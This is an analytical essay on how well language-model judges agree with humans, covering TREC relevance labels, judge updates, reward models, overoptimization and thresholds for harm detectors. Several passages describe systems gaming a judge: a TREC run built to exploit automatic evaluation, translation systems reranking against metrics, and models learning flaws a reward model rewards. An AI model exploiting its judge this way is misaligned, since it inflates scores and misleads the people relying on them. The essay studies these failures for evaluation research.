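Information retrieval researchers disagree about how much this matters when a language model replaces human assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared human relevance labels with labels from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade passages. The two sets of labels ranked 77 runs (sets of search results) from a 2024 TREC track in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. The researchers concluded that automatic labels could replace human ones for measuring the overall effectiveness of runs, although the human assessors were stricter.

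Other studies have also found good rank agreement but poor agreement on levels. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites tau values of 0.87 to 0.94 for UMBRELA on five earlier years of TREC data, but notes that language models often give higher grades than people do. It suggests a minimum tau of 0.9 for replacing human labels.

Critics objected that a tau computed over all runs gives too little information about the best ones. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) used correlations that give more weight to the top of the ranking, and found that agreement fell as the weight increased. Some runs dropped by as many as 50 places under automatic labels. Automatic labels also produced many statistically significant differences between systems that human labels did not support.

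*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) recalculated the TREC 2024 result for smaller groups of runs. Among the 60 best runs by human labels, tau was about 0.84, but among the best 20 it was only 0.51, with 24% of pairs in the wrong order. The run that ranked first under automatic labels ranked fifth under human labels.

A drop from 0.89 to 0.51 doesn't prove that the automatic labels are worse for good systems, because range restriction alone could cause a large drop. The human ranking was also uncertain, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, because assessors labelled results for only 27 queries. It would be useful to know the tau between two groups of human assessors for the same 20 runs. If that were also about 0.5, the language model would be no worse than another group of people.

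One run ranked fifth under automatic labels and 28th under human ones, a difference that range restriction can't easily explain. Its developers had built it from a language model's relevance judgments to exploit this kind of evaluation.

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison the following year in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, using labels from several language models. They again concluded that automatic evaluation was a reliable substitute for human evaluation at the level of whole runs. They don't directly answer the objection about the top of the ranking, but their published scores can be used to check it. For nDCG@30, a measure of the first 30 results, tau is about 0.92 across all 46 runs but 0.51 among the ten ranked highest by human labels.

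These ten runs were very close together. Both sets of labels put the same two runs first, and 11 of the 45 pairs changed order. In all 11 pairs, the human scores differed by less than 0.018, while scores across all 46 runs ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. With only 22 queries, human labels probably can't establish the order of such similar runs, so the low tau is weak evidence that the automatic labels are wrong. That doesn't mean they can be trusted on such small gaps. Switching from human to automatic labels barely changed one of the ten scores but lowered another by 0.044, more than twice the largest of those 11 gaps.

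The best argument for automatic labels is that they are cheaper than human ones. TREC's assessors covered only 22 of the 105 queries in 2025, while a language model can label results for all of them. The extra queries are especially useful for comparing close systems because they reduce noise, although they don't reduce bias.

Agreement isn't always high at the system level either. In another TREC 2025 track, on systems that help readers judge whether news is trustworthy, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.87 between automatic and human rankings for one task and 0.68 for the other.

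### Systems better than the judge

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) raises the more basic objection that any evaluation must rank the best systems too low, whether its labels come from people or machines. This is because a search system loses points when it finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly labels irrelevant.

The best systems would certainly score lower than they should, but they wouldn't necessarily rank lower. The lenient judge would give a flawless system a pass rate of 98%, which is still higher than any weaker system's, provided the judge makes errors at the same rate for all of them. A weaker system could overtake the flawless one only if its bad answers were mainly of the kinds the judge passes. This could easily happen if the system uses the same language model as the judge, and the paper predicts such overlap.

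### New systems

A validation study measures a judge's errors on the systems available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when newer systems replace those systems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three language models to choose the correct answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Some of the training answers came from older, weaker models, which solved 17 to 26% of difficult maths problems. Others came from mostly newer models, which solved 42 to 50%.

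On the maths problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate when it judged the stronger models' answers. Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger models' answers, and these were more accurate than the original judges on the same pairs in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that the drop was not only due to stronger models' answers being harder to judge. The retrained judges also judged the weaker models' answers about as well as the original judges did. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training.

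These judges were fairly small models with special training, so a large model with only a prompt might judge new systems more accurately. The experiment also doesn't show how a ranking would change, because both answers in each pair came from the same model. A fall in accuracy on a new system could mean that the judge misses more of its errors and overrates it, or that the judge rejects more of its good answers and underrates it.

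### New versions of the judge

A team might also replace the lenient judge with one that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, which would raise J from 0.38 to 0.70.

| System | People would pass | Old judge passes | New judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 79.0% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 82.8% | 62% |
| C | 70% | 86.6% | 69% |
| D | 80% | 90.4% | 76% |

Both judges rank the systems perfectly, but their scores are not comparable. If the team then builds a system whose answers people would pass 85% of the time, the new judge will give it 79.5%, which looks like a large drop from D's old score of 90.4%. Score gaps are not comparable either, since a 3.8-point lead corresponded to 10 points in human approval under the old judge and corresponds to about 5.4 under the new one.

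Real updates can cause shifts of this size. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of old and new models on the Brazilian practice essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Update | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.02 to −0.00 |
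| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.12 to +0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

The judges' agreement with people changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change only their severity and not their agreement. Weighted kappa depends on the level of the scores as well as their order, so some of these changes probably come from the shift in severity itself. The changes in kappa don't show whether the new versions put the essays in a different order.

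An update can also make a judge's scores much coarser. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a process that uses a language model judge to select the best 30% of a set of proposals. After an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selected proposals changed. Choosing 30% at random would have changed about 70% of them, so the overlap between the old and new selections was not far above chance.

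Newer versions aren't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared each judge with the next larger model or newer release in its family, on several datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Both were for the upgrade from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter one, on different datasets. Successive releases of the MiniMax model differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy.

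The effect of a model upgrade on agreement with human labels also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), successive versions of Gemini Flash labelled search results from TREC 2019. With UMBRELA's prompt, the share of labels that exactly matched human ones peaked at 48% in version 3.6 and then declined. With another method, it rose from 45% in version 2.5 to about 52% in the 3.x versions.

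When scores change after an update, a team needs to know whether the system or the judge caused the change. A new prompt can change the judge even if the model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this with an instruction to choose the lower score when two seem plausible. The team can check for such changes by rescoring a fixed set of old answers with every new version of the judge. Because the answers haven't changed, any shift in their average score beyond the judge's normal random variation must come from the judge. The team also needs human labels for those answers to find out which version is closer to human judgment.

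## What kind of agreement does training on a judge's scores need?

Developers also use a judge's scores to improve a system. They generate several answers to each prompt, have the judge score them, and use the scores to decide which answers the system should give or learn from. Some methods only need the judge to rank the answers to each prompt correctly, while others also depend on the gaps between scores or on the scores' absolute values.

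### Which changes to the scores make no difference

The simplest method is *best-of-n*, in which the system writes n answers to a prompt and outputs the one with the highest score. Changing the scores doesn't affect the choice as long as the answers to each prompt stay in the same order.

In *policy gradient* training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One such method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If rᵢ is the score of answer i, its training signal is

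Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive signal makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the average removes any constant the judge adds to all the scores for a prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any uniform stretching or shrinking of those scores. Uneven changes in the gaps between scores still affect the signal.

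Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The developer maximises

average score − β·KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the trained model's answers. It is 0 if training changes nothing. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so for any two answers

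π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] · exp[(r₁ − r₂)/β]

Only the difference between the two scores appears, so a constant added to both cancels. The size of the difference matters a great deal because it is in the exponent. The table shows what each method does with three answers that start equally likely, with β = 1. The variance in the GRPO signals is calculated by dividing by the number of answers.

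| Scores | Best-of-3 chooses | GRPO signals | Probability of the third answer at the KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Third | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 67% |
| 101, 102, 103 | Third | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 67% |
| 2, 4, 6 | Third | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 87% |
| 1, 1.1, 1.2 | Third | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 37% |
| 1, 2, 10 | Third | −0.83, −0.58, 1.41 | Over 99.9% |

All five sets of scores have the same order, so best-of-n picks the same answer whichever set it uses. At the optimum under the KL penalty, the third answer's probability ranges from barely more than its original 33% to nearly 100%, depending on the set. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum, but the scores still push it in that direction.

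Judges can also filter training data, a use that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mention in *RewardBench 2*. If a developer keeps every answer that scores at least 4 out of 5, a judge that scores one point too high lets in answers that people would give a 3. Filtering at a fixed score therefore needs accurate scores, at least near the cut-off. Keeping the best answer to each prompt needs only the right order among the answers to that prompt. Keeping the best 30% of all answers still works if the judge scores everything too high, but only if it does so by the same amount on every prompt.

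### Why a good ranking of systems is not enough

Except for filtering across prompts, these methods all compare answers to the same prompt, usually from the same model. A judge can rank systems perfectly without being able to compare such answers.

Suppose a judge identifies each system by its style and passes a random 50% of A's answers, 60% of B's, 70% of C's and 80% of D's. These rates match the human pass rates exactly, so the judge has absolute agreement at the system level. But within each system it passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so its Youden's J is 0. Training system A on the judge's verdicts would not improve A's answers.

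A judge could instead order the answers to every prompt perfectly but shift all the scores for a prompt by an arbitrary amount that varies between prompts. Such a judge would be ideal for best-of-n and GRPO, but a pass mark applied to its scores would be meaningless. WMT's segment-level measures, which compare translations of the same text, are therefore more relevant to training than its system-level ones.

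The lenient judge lies between these extremes. Suppose system A writes four answers to each prompt, each with a 50% chance of being good, and outputs a random one of those the judge passes. With a perfect judge, 94% of the outputs would be good. With the lenient judge, only 62% would be, because 49 of every 79 answers it passes are good. Writing more answers would not help, since the judge gives every answer it passes the same score. The KL-penalised optimum has the same ceiling of 62%, because it makes all the passed answers more likely by the same factor.

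### What reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has chosen the better one. Developers then assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r₁ − r₂)])

Training minimises the average of log(1 + exp[r(rejected) − r(chosen)]), which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one.

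Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result of either formula, so the comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) added a penalty on the square of each score when they trained their reward models. This keeps the scores near zero, but it doesn't make zero the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A model trained only on comparisons suits best-of-n, GRPO and KL-penalised training, but filtering at a fixed score would require extra human labels.

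The comparisons partly determine the gaps between scores. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to 75% of people preferring the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2.2 to 90%. But the gap reflects how often people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than an important one that divides people. If annotators always choose the same answer, a larger gap keeps reducing the loss, so the size of the gap depends on incidental details such as when training stopped. KL-penalised training then puts this partly arbitrary gap in an exponent.

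### Does accuracy on pairs predict the trained model?

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the highest score. Each comparison is among answers to the same prompt, whereas WMT's pairwise accuracy counted pairs of systems.

That is the right kind of agreement for best-of-n. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Accuracy also works fairly well for imperfect models. In *RewardBench 2*, a judge mostly has to find the one good answer among four. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and the models' *RewardBench 2* scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Some of the models were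 much weaker than others, which helps to produce a high correlation.

The result was less clear for policy gradient training, where test scores could be used to rule out poor reward models but not to choose between decent ones. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. Reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the language model's average benchmark score from 54.1 to about 60. But results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, as was the case for some of the highest-scoring reward models.

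Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the "true" standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect judges. The judges' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the results for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. This test favours accuracy, because the models differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, while real reward models also differ in the kinds of error they make. Even here, judges with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Calibration error, which measures how far a judge's confidence is from how often it is right, barely predicted the quality of the results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

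Accuracy can mislead partly because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues studied *reward variance*, the variance of a judge's scores over a model's likely answers. If these answers get almost the same score, as with 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the scores provide little training signal. They proved a lower bound on the time policy gradient training needs to achieve a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times higher.

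In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They made a perfectly accurate judge with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ordered only 59 to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers but had about three to six times the variance. The language model improved more slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate judge than with less accurate ones. At first, it improved more slowly even with ArmoRM's original scores than with one of the reward models trained to imitate them. The advantage of the imperfect judges was temporary, because with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

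After one pass through the training prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The comparison included a judge that the researchers had deliberately made accurate but ineffective, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The experiment used a method that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which would undo a uniform compression of a prompt's scores, so this problem should be smaller there. However, dividing by a very small standard deviation also amplifies noise in the scores.

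The variance of the scores depends on the model in training as well as the judge. Suppose GRPO uses groups of eight answers, and each answer from system D has an 80% chance of being good. The lenient judge would pass all eight in 45% of groups, and these groups provide no training signal because every score is the same. A perfect judge would pass all eight in only 17%. For system A, with a 50% chance of a good answer, the lenient judge would pass all eight in 15% of groups, so it gives A a usable signal more often than D. Razin and colleagues experimented with public reward models and found that the best one varied between language models, so a single leaderboard can't show which reward model is best for each language model.

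Newer work suggests that some errors matter much more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. According to the researchers, an error may be harmless if the language model almost never writes the misjudged answer, or if the reward model scores that answer below the language model's current average, because training then discourages the answer whatever its exact score.

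An error in a judge's scores can even help training. Suppose an excellent answer is rare, a mediocre one is common, and their correct scores are 1 and 0.8, with −1 for everything else. Because the model writes the mediocre answer more often, training first makes that answer much more likely, and the model can then keep giving it for a long time. If the judge wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, training would lead the model directly to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and found a similar effect when they trained a real one, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following either could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving marks only for following both could teach it both.

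They also tested a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize errors on answers scoring below the model's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a judge chose an answer for the right reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse, though both judges' scores kept rising. When RRM-32B chose the right answer, its stated reasons were wrong 37 to 62% of the time, compared with 20 to 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, if a judge correctly chooses a sympathetic reply but does so because it contains bullet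 points, the model can learn to add bullet points.

Across seven judges, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the models trained on their scores. A stricter score, which counted a choice only if the reasons were also right, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The weak result for accuracy comes almost entirely from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, which all belong to one family of models, the figures that Lai and colleagues published give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy may therefore work reasonably well for comparing closely related judges but fail to identify a judge whose scores ruin the training.

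Two other findings support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate negatively with the results of training. That benchmark also failed to predict how well judges rank systems. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports rank correlations with the results of PPO of 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks and 0.37 for its own. It appears from these values that only six reward models were involved, too few to distinguish any of the correlations from zero.

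A developer can reasonably use accuracy to discard bad judges, preferably measuring it on answers from the model that will be trained. To choose among the rest, the developer needs to do short training runs and have people check the results.

### Optimizing too hard

A very accurate judge can still fail if a developer optimizes against it hard enough. Suppose another judge gives 8 to every good answer from system A and 5 to nearly every bad one, but gives 10 to the remaining bad answers, which make up 1% of all answers. This judge orders 98% of pairs of good and bad answers correctly. The table shows what happens when system A outputs the highest-scoring of n answers.

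| Number of answers | Judge's average score | People would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.55 | 50% |
| 4 | 7.91 | 90% |
| 16 | 8.30 | 85% |
| 64 | 8.95 | 53% |
| 256 | 9.85 | 8% |

As the number of answers to choose from grows, the judge's score keeps rising, while quality first improves and then collapses. The rare answer that the judge badly overrates seldom appears among four answers but almost always appears among 256, and it is selected whenever it appears.

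Researchers call this *overoptimization*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard early study of it in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They used KL divergence to measure how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point. For best-of-n, this divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n. Quality first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell.

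Later work has examined when quality falls and how much optimization a judge can withstand. Wen and colleagues started from the simplest case, in which the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Quality then never falls. If σ_q² is the variance of quality and σ_z² that of the noise, a fixed share of any gain in the score is real:

share of the gain that is real = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_z²)

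In this case, the scores of a judge with 75% accuracy would be equal parts quality and noise, so half of any gain would be real. Quality barely fell with some of the judges that Wen and colleagues tested, as this theory predicts, but it clearly fell with others of similar accuracy. A fall requires errors that are unlike simple noise, such as the bad answers that get a 10 in the example. Accuracy measures how many errors a judge makes, but not whether they occur at the top of the scale.

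The 2022 study found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Allowing more divergence, K, helps only until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the reward model doesn't have enough information to find better answers. Because this limit is logarithmic, doubling M raises it by only about 0.7. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by about 40%.

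To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then found the best result each could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in those results and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results give little reason to prefer one over the other. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M (57%) or its square root (80%). The experiment used no human labels and did not train a language model. Under the rule, quality levels off, so the rule does not explain why quality sometimes falls.

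### When the judge becomes the target

Optimization also changes the answers the judge has to evaluate, so the judge's earlier validation may no longer apply. For example, once system A has learned to output one of four answers that the lenient judge passes, the judge passes 99.8% of A's outputs, but people would pass only 62%. A's pass rate from the judge is now higher than D's, which is 90.4%, even though people would still pass far more of D's outputs (80%).

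The judge has not changed. It caught 40% of A's bad answers in the original validation, but it catches less than 1% of those in the new outputs, because the selection has already removed nearly all the bad answers the judge can recognise. Its J for system A has dropped from 0.38 to almost 0. A team that relied on the old validation would expect the judge to find far more of the remaining errors than it can.

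Machine translation systems do the same thing when they *rerank* with a metric, which means generating many candidate translations and outputting the one with the highest metric score. In a variant called minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system outputs the candidate most similar to the others, often according to a metric. WMT's organisers released automatic rankings of the 2025 systems before the human evaluation was ready. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warn that these rankings may favour systems that rerank, and say that the human ranking would replace them.

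For most languages, the organisers averaged five scores to reduce the problem. Three came from metrics trained on human ratings, including XCOMET, and two from language models prompted with a method called GEMBA-ESA. The organisers included the language models to offset any bias towards systems that rerank, but some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward model. The trained metrics also tend to agree with one another, so a system that reranks with one of them may gain on all three.

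In the English-to-Czech results, a system called Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score, but at least 29 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1 was the judge. A system tuned to trained metrics would produce this pattern, but GPT-4.1 may have biases of its own, so the scores alone can't prove that tuning is the cause. In the later comparison, COMET-22 agreed better with human ratings once the organisers removed such systems.

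Kocmi and colleagues also used the automatic ranking to help choose which systems people would evaluate. That ranking became the official result for the systems left out, so human ratings could not correct any advantage those systems had gained by optimizing for the metrics.

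## When does a release or deployment decision need correct levels?

Besides training models on a judge's scores, AI developers use judges to decide whether to release a model and which of its outputs should reach users. Some of these decisions only require the judge to rank things in the right order, while others go wrong unless its scores are at the right level.

### Four decisions

Choosing the better of two models requires only that the judge put them in the right order, which even a very lenient judge can do.

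Often a developer asks instead whether a new model is no worse than the one it would replace. General leniency cancels when the same judge scores both, but the models may be so close in quality that the gap between them does not outweigh a difference in the judge's errors. Suppose a team already uses system D, which gives 80% good answers and has a pass rate of 90.4% from the lenient judge. A new version gives only 70% good answers, but its bad answers are more polished, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.40 to 0.27. The judge passes 90.5% of the new version's answers, so the pass rates do not show the 10-point decline in good answers. Such a drop in specificity is likely if the new version was trained on the same judge's scores.

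If the team would tolerate a small decline, such as 2 points in human approval, it also needs the judge to agree with humans on the size of differences. The lenient judge's pass rate would fall by only 0.76 points when human approval fell by 2, so a team that let the pass rate fall by 2 points would be accepting a decline of more than 5 points in human approval.

A rule such as "at least 75% good answers" compares a rate with a fixed limit, so it requires absolute agreement at the system level, at least near the limit. The judge can still be wrong about many individual answers if its errors cancel out in the total.

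When the judge accepts or blocks single outputs, it needs absolute agreement at the item level, because errors that cancel out in aggregate still affect individual outputs. If the lenient judge filters system D's answers, then out of every 100 it blocks 8 of the 20 bad ones and 1.6 of the 80 good ones. Good answers rise from 80% to 87% of what users see.

### Rare harms

Fixed limits are hardest to check when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 0.1% of an older model's outputs and 0.2% of a newer model's are harmful. A detector flags 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If harmless outputs count as good, the detector has a sensitivity of 0.99, a specificity of 0.90 and a J of 0.89, far above the lenient judge's 0.38. The table shows its results on 100,000 outputs from each model.

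| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 999 | 998 |
| Reported rate of harm | 1.09% | 1.18% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 15% |

The detector ranks the models correctly but misstates how much harm each one produces and how much they differ. It reports 11 times the true rate of harm for the older model and 6 times the true rate for the newer one. The true rate doubled from the older model to the newer one, but the reported rate rose by only 8%. Most of the flags are false because harmless outputs are so common that the 1% the detector wrongly flags outnumber all the harmful outputs.

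Even the models' order can be wrong if the detector's false positive rate differs slightly between them. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of the newer model's harmless outputs instead of 1%, that model's reported rate would be 1.08%, and it would look slightly safer than the older model despite doing twice as much harm.

One remedy is for people to check every flagged output. They would read a little over 1% of the total and confirm 90 harmful outputs from the older model and 180 from the newer one. The doubling would be obvious, and both rates would be only 10% too low. The reviewers would not find the harmful outputs the detector missed, so this works only if the detector misses few of them, or at least misses the same share for both models.

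### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

Collot and colleagues, who recommend J for choosing judges, tested this recommendation with 100,000 simulated choices. In each, a team had three judges, five models to compare and 800 labelled examples. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so choosing by it always gives the same judge as choosing by J. This method chose the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common measure that ignores correctly passed outputs.

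The simulation suits J particularly well. The judges' error rates were random numbers between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing, and J is very good at eliminating those. Real candidate judges usually differ less from one another. Each simulated judge also had the same error rates for every model, which may not be true of real judges.

J determines the size of the gap the judge shows, but not the noise around it. For rare harms, most of the noise comes from false alarms. The next table compares the detector above with a narrower one that catches far fewer harmful outputs but almost never flags a harmless one. The last row gives the number of outputs needed from each model for the expected gap to equal two standard errors.

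| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90% | 50% |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Reported rates for the two models | 1.09% and 1.18% | 0.06% and 0.11% |
| Outputs needed from each model | 113,000 | 27,000 |

The narrow detector has a much lower J, but it needs only a quarter as many outputs to tell the models apart, and it makes the doubling of harm easy to see. An example from Collot and colleagues has the same problem in a milder form. On data with 20% violations, they prefer a judge that catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses to one that catches 20% and flags nothing wrongly. Their choice has the higher J, 0.225 against 0.20, but the judge with no false flags would need about a fifth fewer responses to distinguish a model with 20% violations from one with 25%.

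J is a sensible default when good and bad outputs are both common. For rare harms, a team should use the rates it expects to calculate how many outputs each judge would need.

Neither detector estimates the level correctly. With a limit of 0.15%, the broad detector would reject both models and the narrow one would accept both, although only the older model meets the limit.

### ROC curves and the choice of threshold

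Many judges give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a verdict. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of bad outputs that the judge fails against the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails, for every possible threshold. A perfect judge's curve passes through the top left corner, and the curve of a judge that guesses follows the diagonal. J is the height of the curve above that diagonal at the chosen threshold.

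The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random bad output scores lower than a random good one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures rank agreement between items.

Suppose the lenient judge's verdicts come from scores out of 100. The scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 for bad answers, a mean of 68 for good ones, and a standard deviation of 10 for each group. The AUC is then 0.90. A threshold of 47.5 gives the earlier sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.40, but the team could choose a different threshold.

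| Threshold | Youden's J | A | B | C | D | Systems above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5 | 0.38 | 79.0% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 90.4% | All four |
| 55 | 0.59 | 60.6% | 66.5% | 72.5% | 78.4% | D |
| 59 | 0.63 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 62.6% | 69.0% | None |
| 55, after an update adds 5 points to every score | 0.46 | 73.2% | 77.8% | 82.5% | 87.1% | B, C and D |

The AUC is 0.90 and the systems are in the right order in every row, but the number of systems that meet the 75% standard ranges from zero to four. Much of this judge's leniency came from a badly chosen threshold, since moving the threshold to 59 raises J from 0.38 to 0.63.

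Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest J, chosen on separate labelled data. This works well for comparing models because it makes the gaps between them as large as possible, but it fails for the 75% standard because the judge wrongly rejects D at that threshold (59). A threshold of 55 gives the right decisions because its errors happen to cancel when about 76% of answers are good, which is close to the standard. It stops working as soon as an update shifts the scores, and the ROC curve can't be used to detect the problem because the shift doesn't change the curve.

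For decisions about single outputs, the best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, work through the choice for a company that sends doubtful translations to a human reviewer. Lowering the bar for review catches more faulty segments but also sends the reviewer more good ones. This is worthwhile as long as the slope of the ROC curve is greater than

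(good segments × cost of a needless review) / (faulty segments × cost of a missed error)

If one segment in six is faulty and a missed error costs ten times as much as a needless review, the company should choose the point where the curve's slope falls to (5 × 1)/(1 × 10) = 0.5.

Youden's J is highest at the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve equals 1. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, using that threshold means treating one missed harmful output as equal to 999 wrongly blocked harmless ones. A developer may well accept that ratio for some harms, but should choose it deliberately.

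### What ROC analysis found in translation

Garland and Berger also applied ROC analysis to human ratings from WMT23, counting a segment as faulty if it had any marked error. The table shows the AUC of four judges on Chinese-to-English translations by the systems at the top, middle and bottom of WMT's list, with margins of error of 0.03 to 0.04.

| Judge | Top system | Middle system | Bottom system |
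|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| CometKiwi | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| prismSrc | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Random-sysname | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The judges rank in the same order as in WMT's own results. This is a fairly easy test, because Garland and Berger deliberately picked two strong judges and two weak ones, and the weakest gives nearly random scores.

The decline from right to left matters more for deployment. The judges separated good segments from faulty ones least well when the translations came from the best system, and the same happened for English to German. Better systems probably make subtler errors. A threshold set on an older system's output may therefore let through a larger share of a better system's errors, even though the better system makes fewer errors overall.

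AUC also averages over thresholds that a team would never use. On the bottom system's translations, CometKiwi had a higher AUC than prismSrc and was better at finding faulty segments, but prismSrc was better at picking out a small set of error-free ones. A company that wanted to publish translations without review would choose the wrong judge if it compared AUCs.

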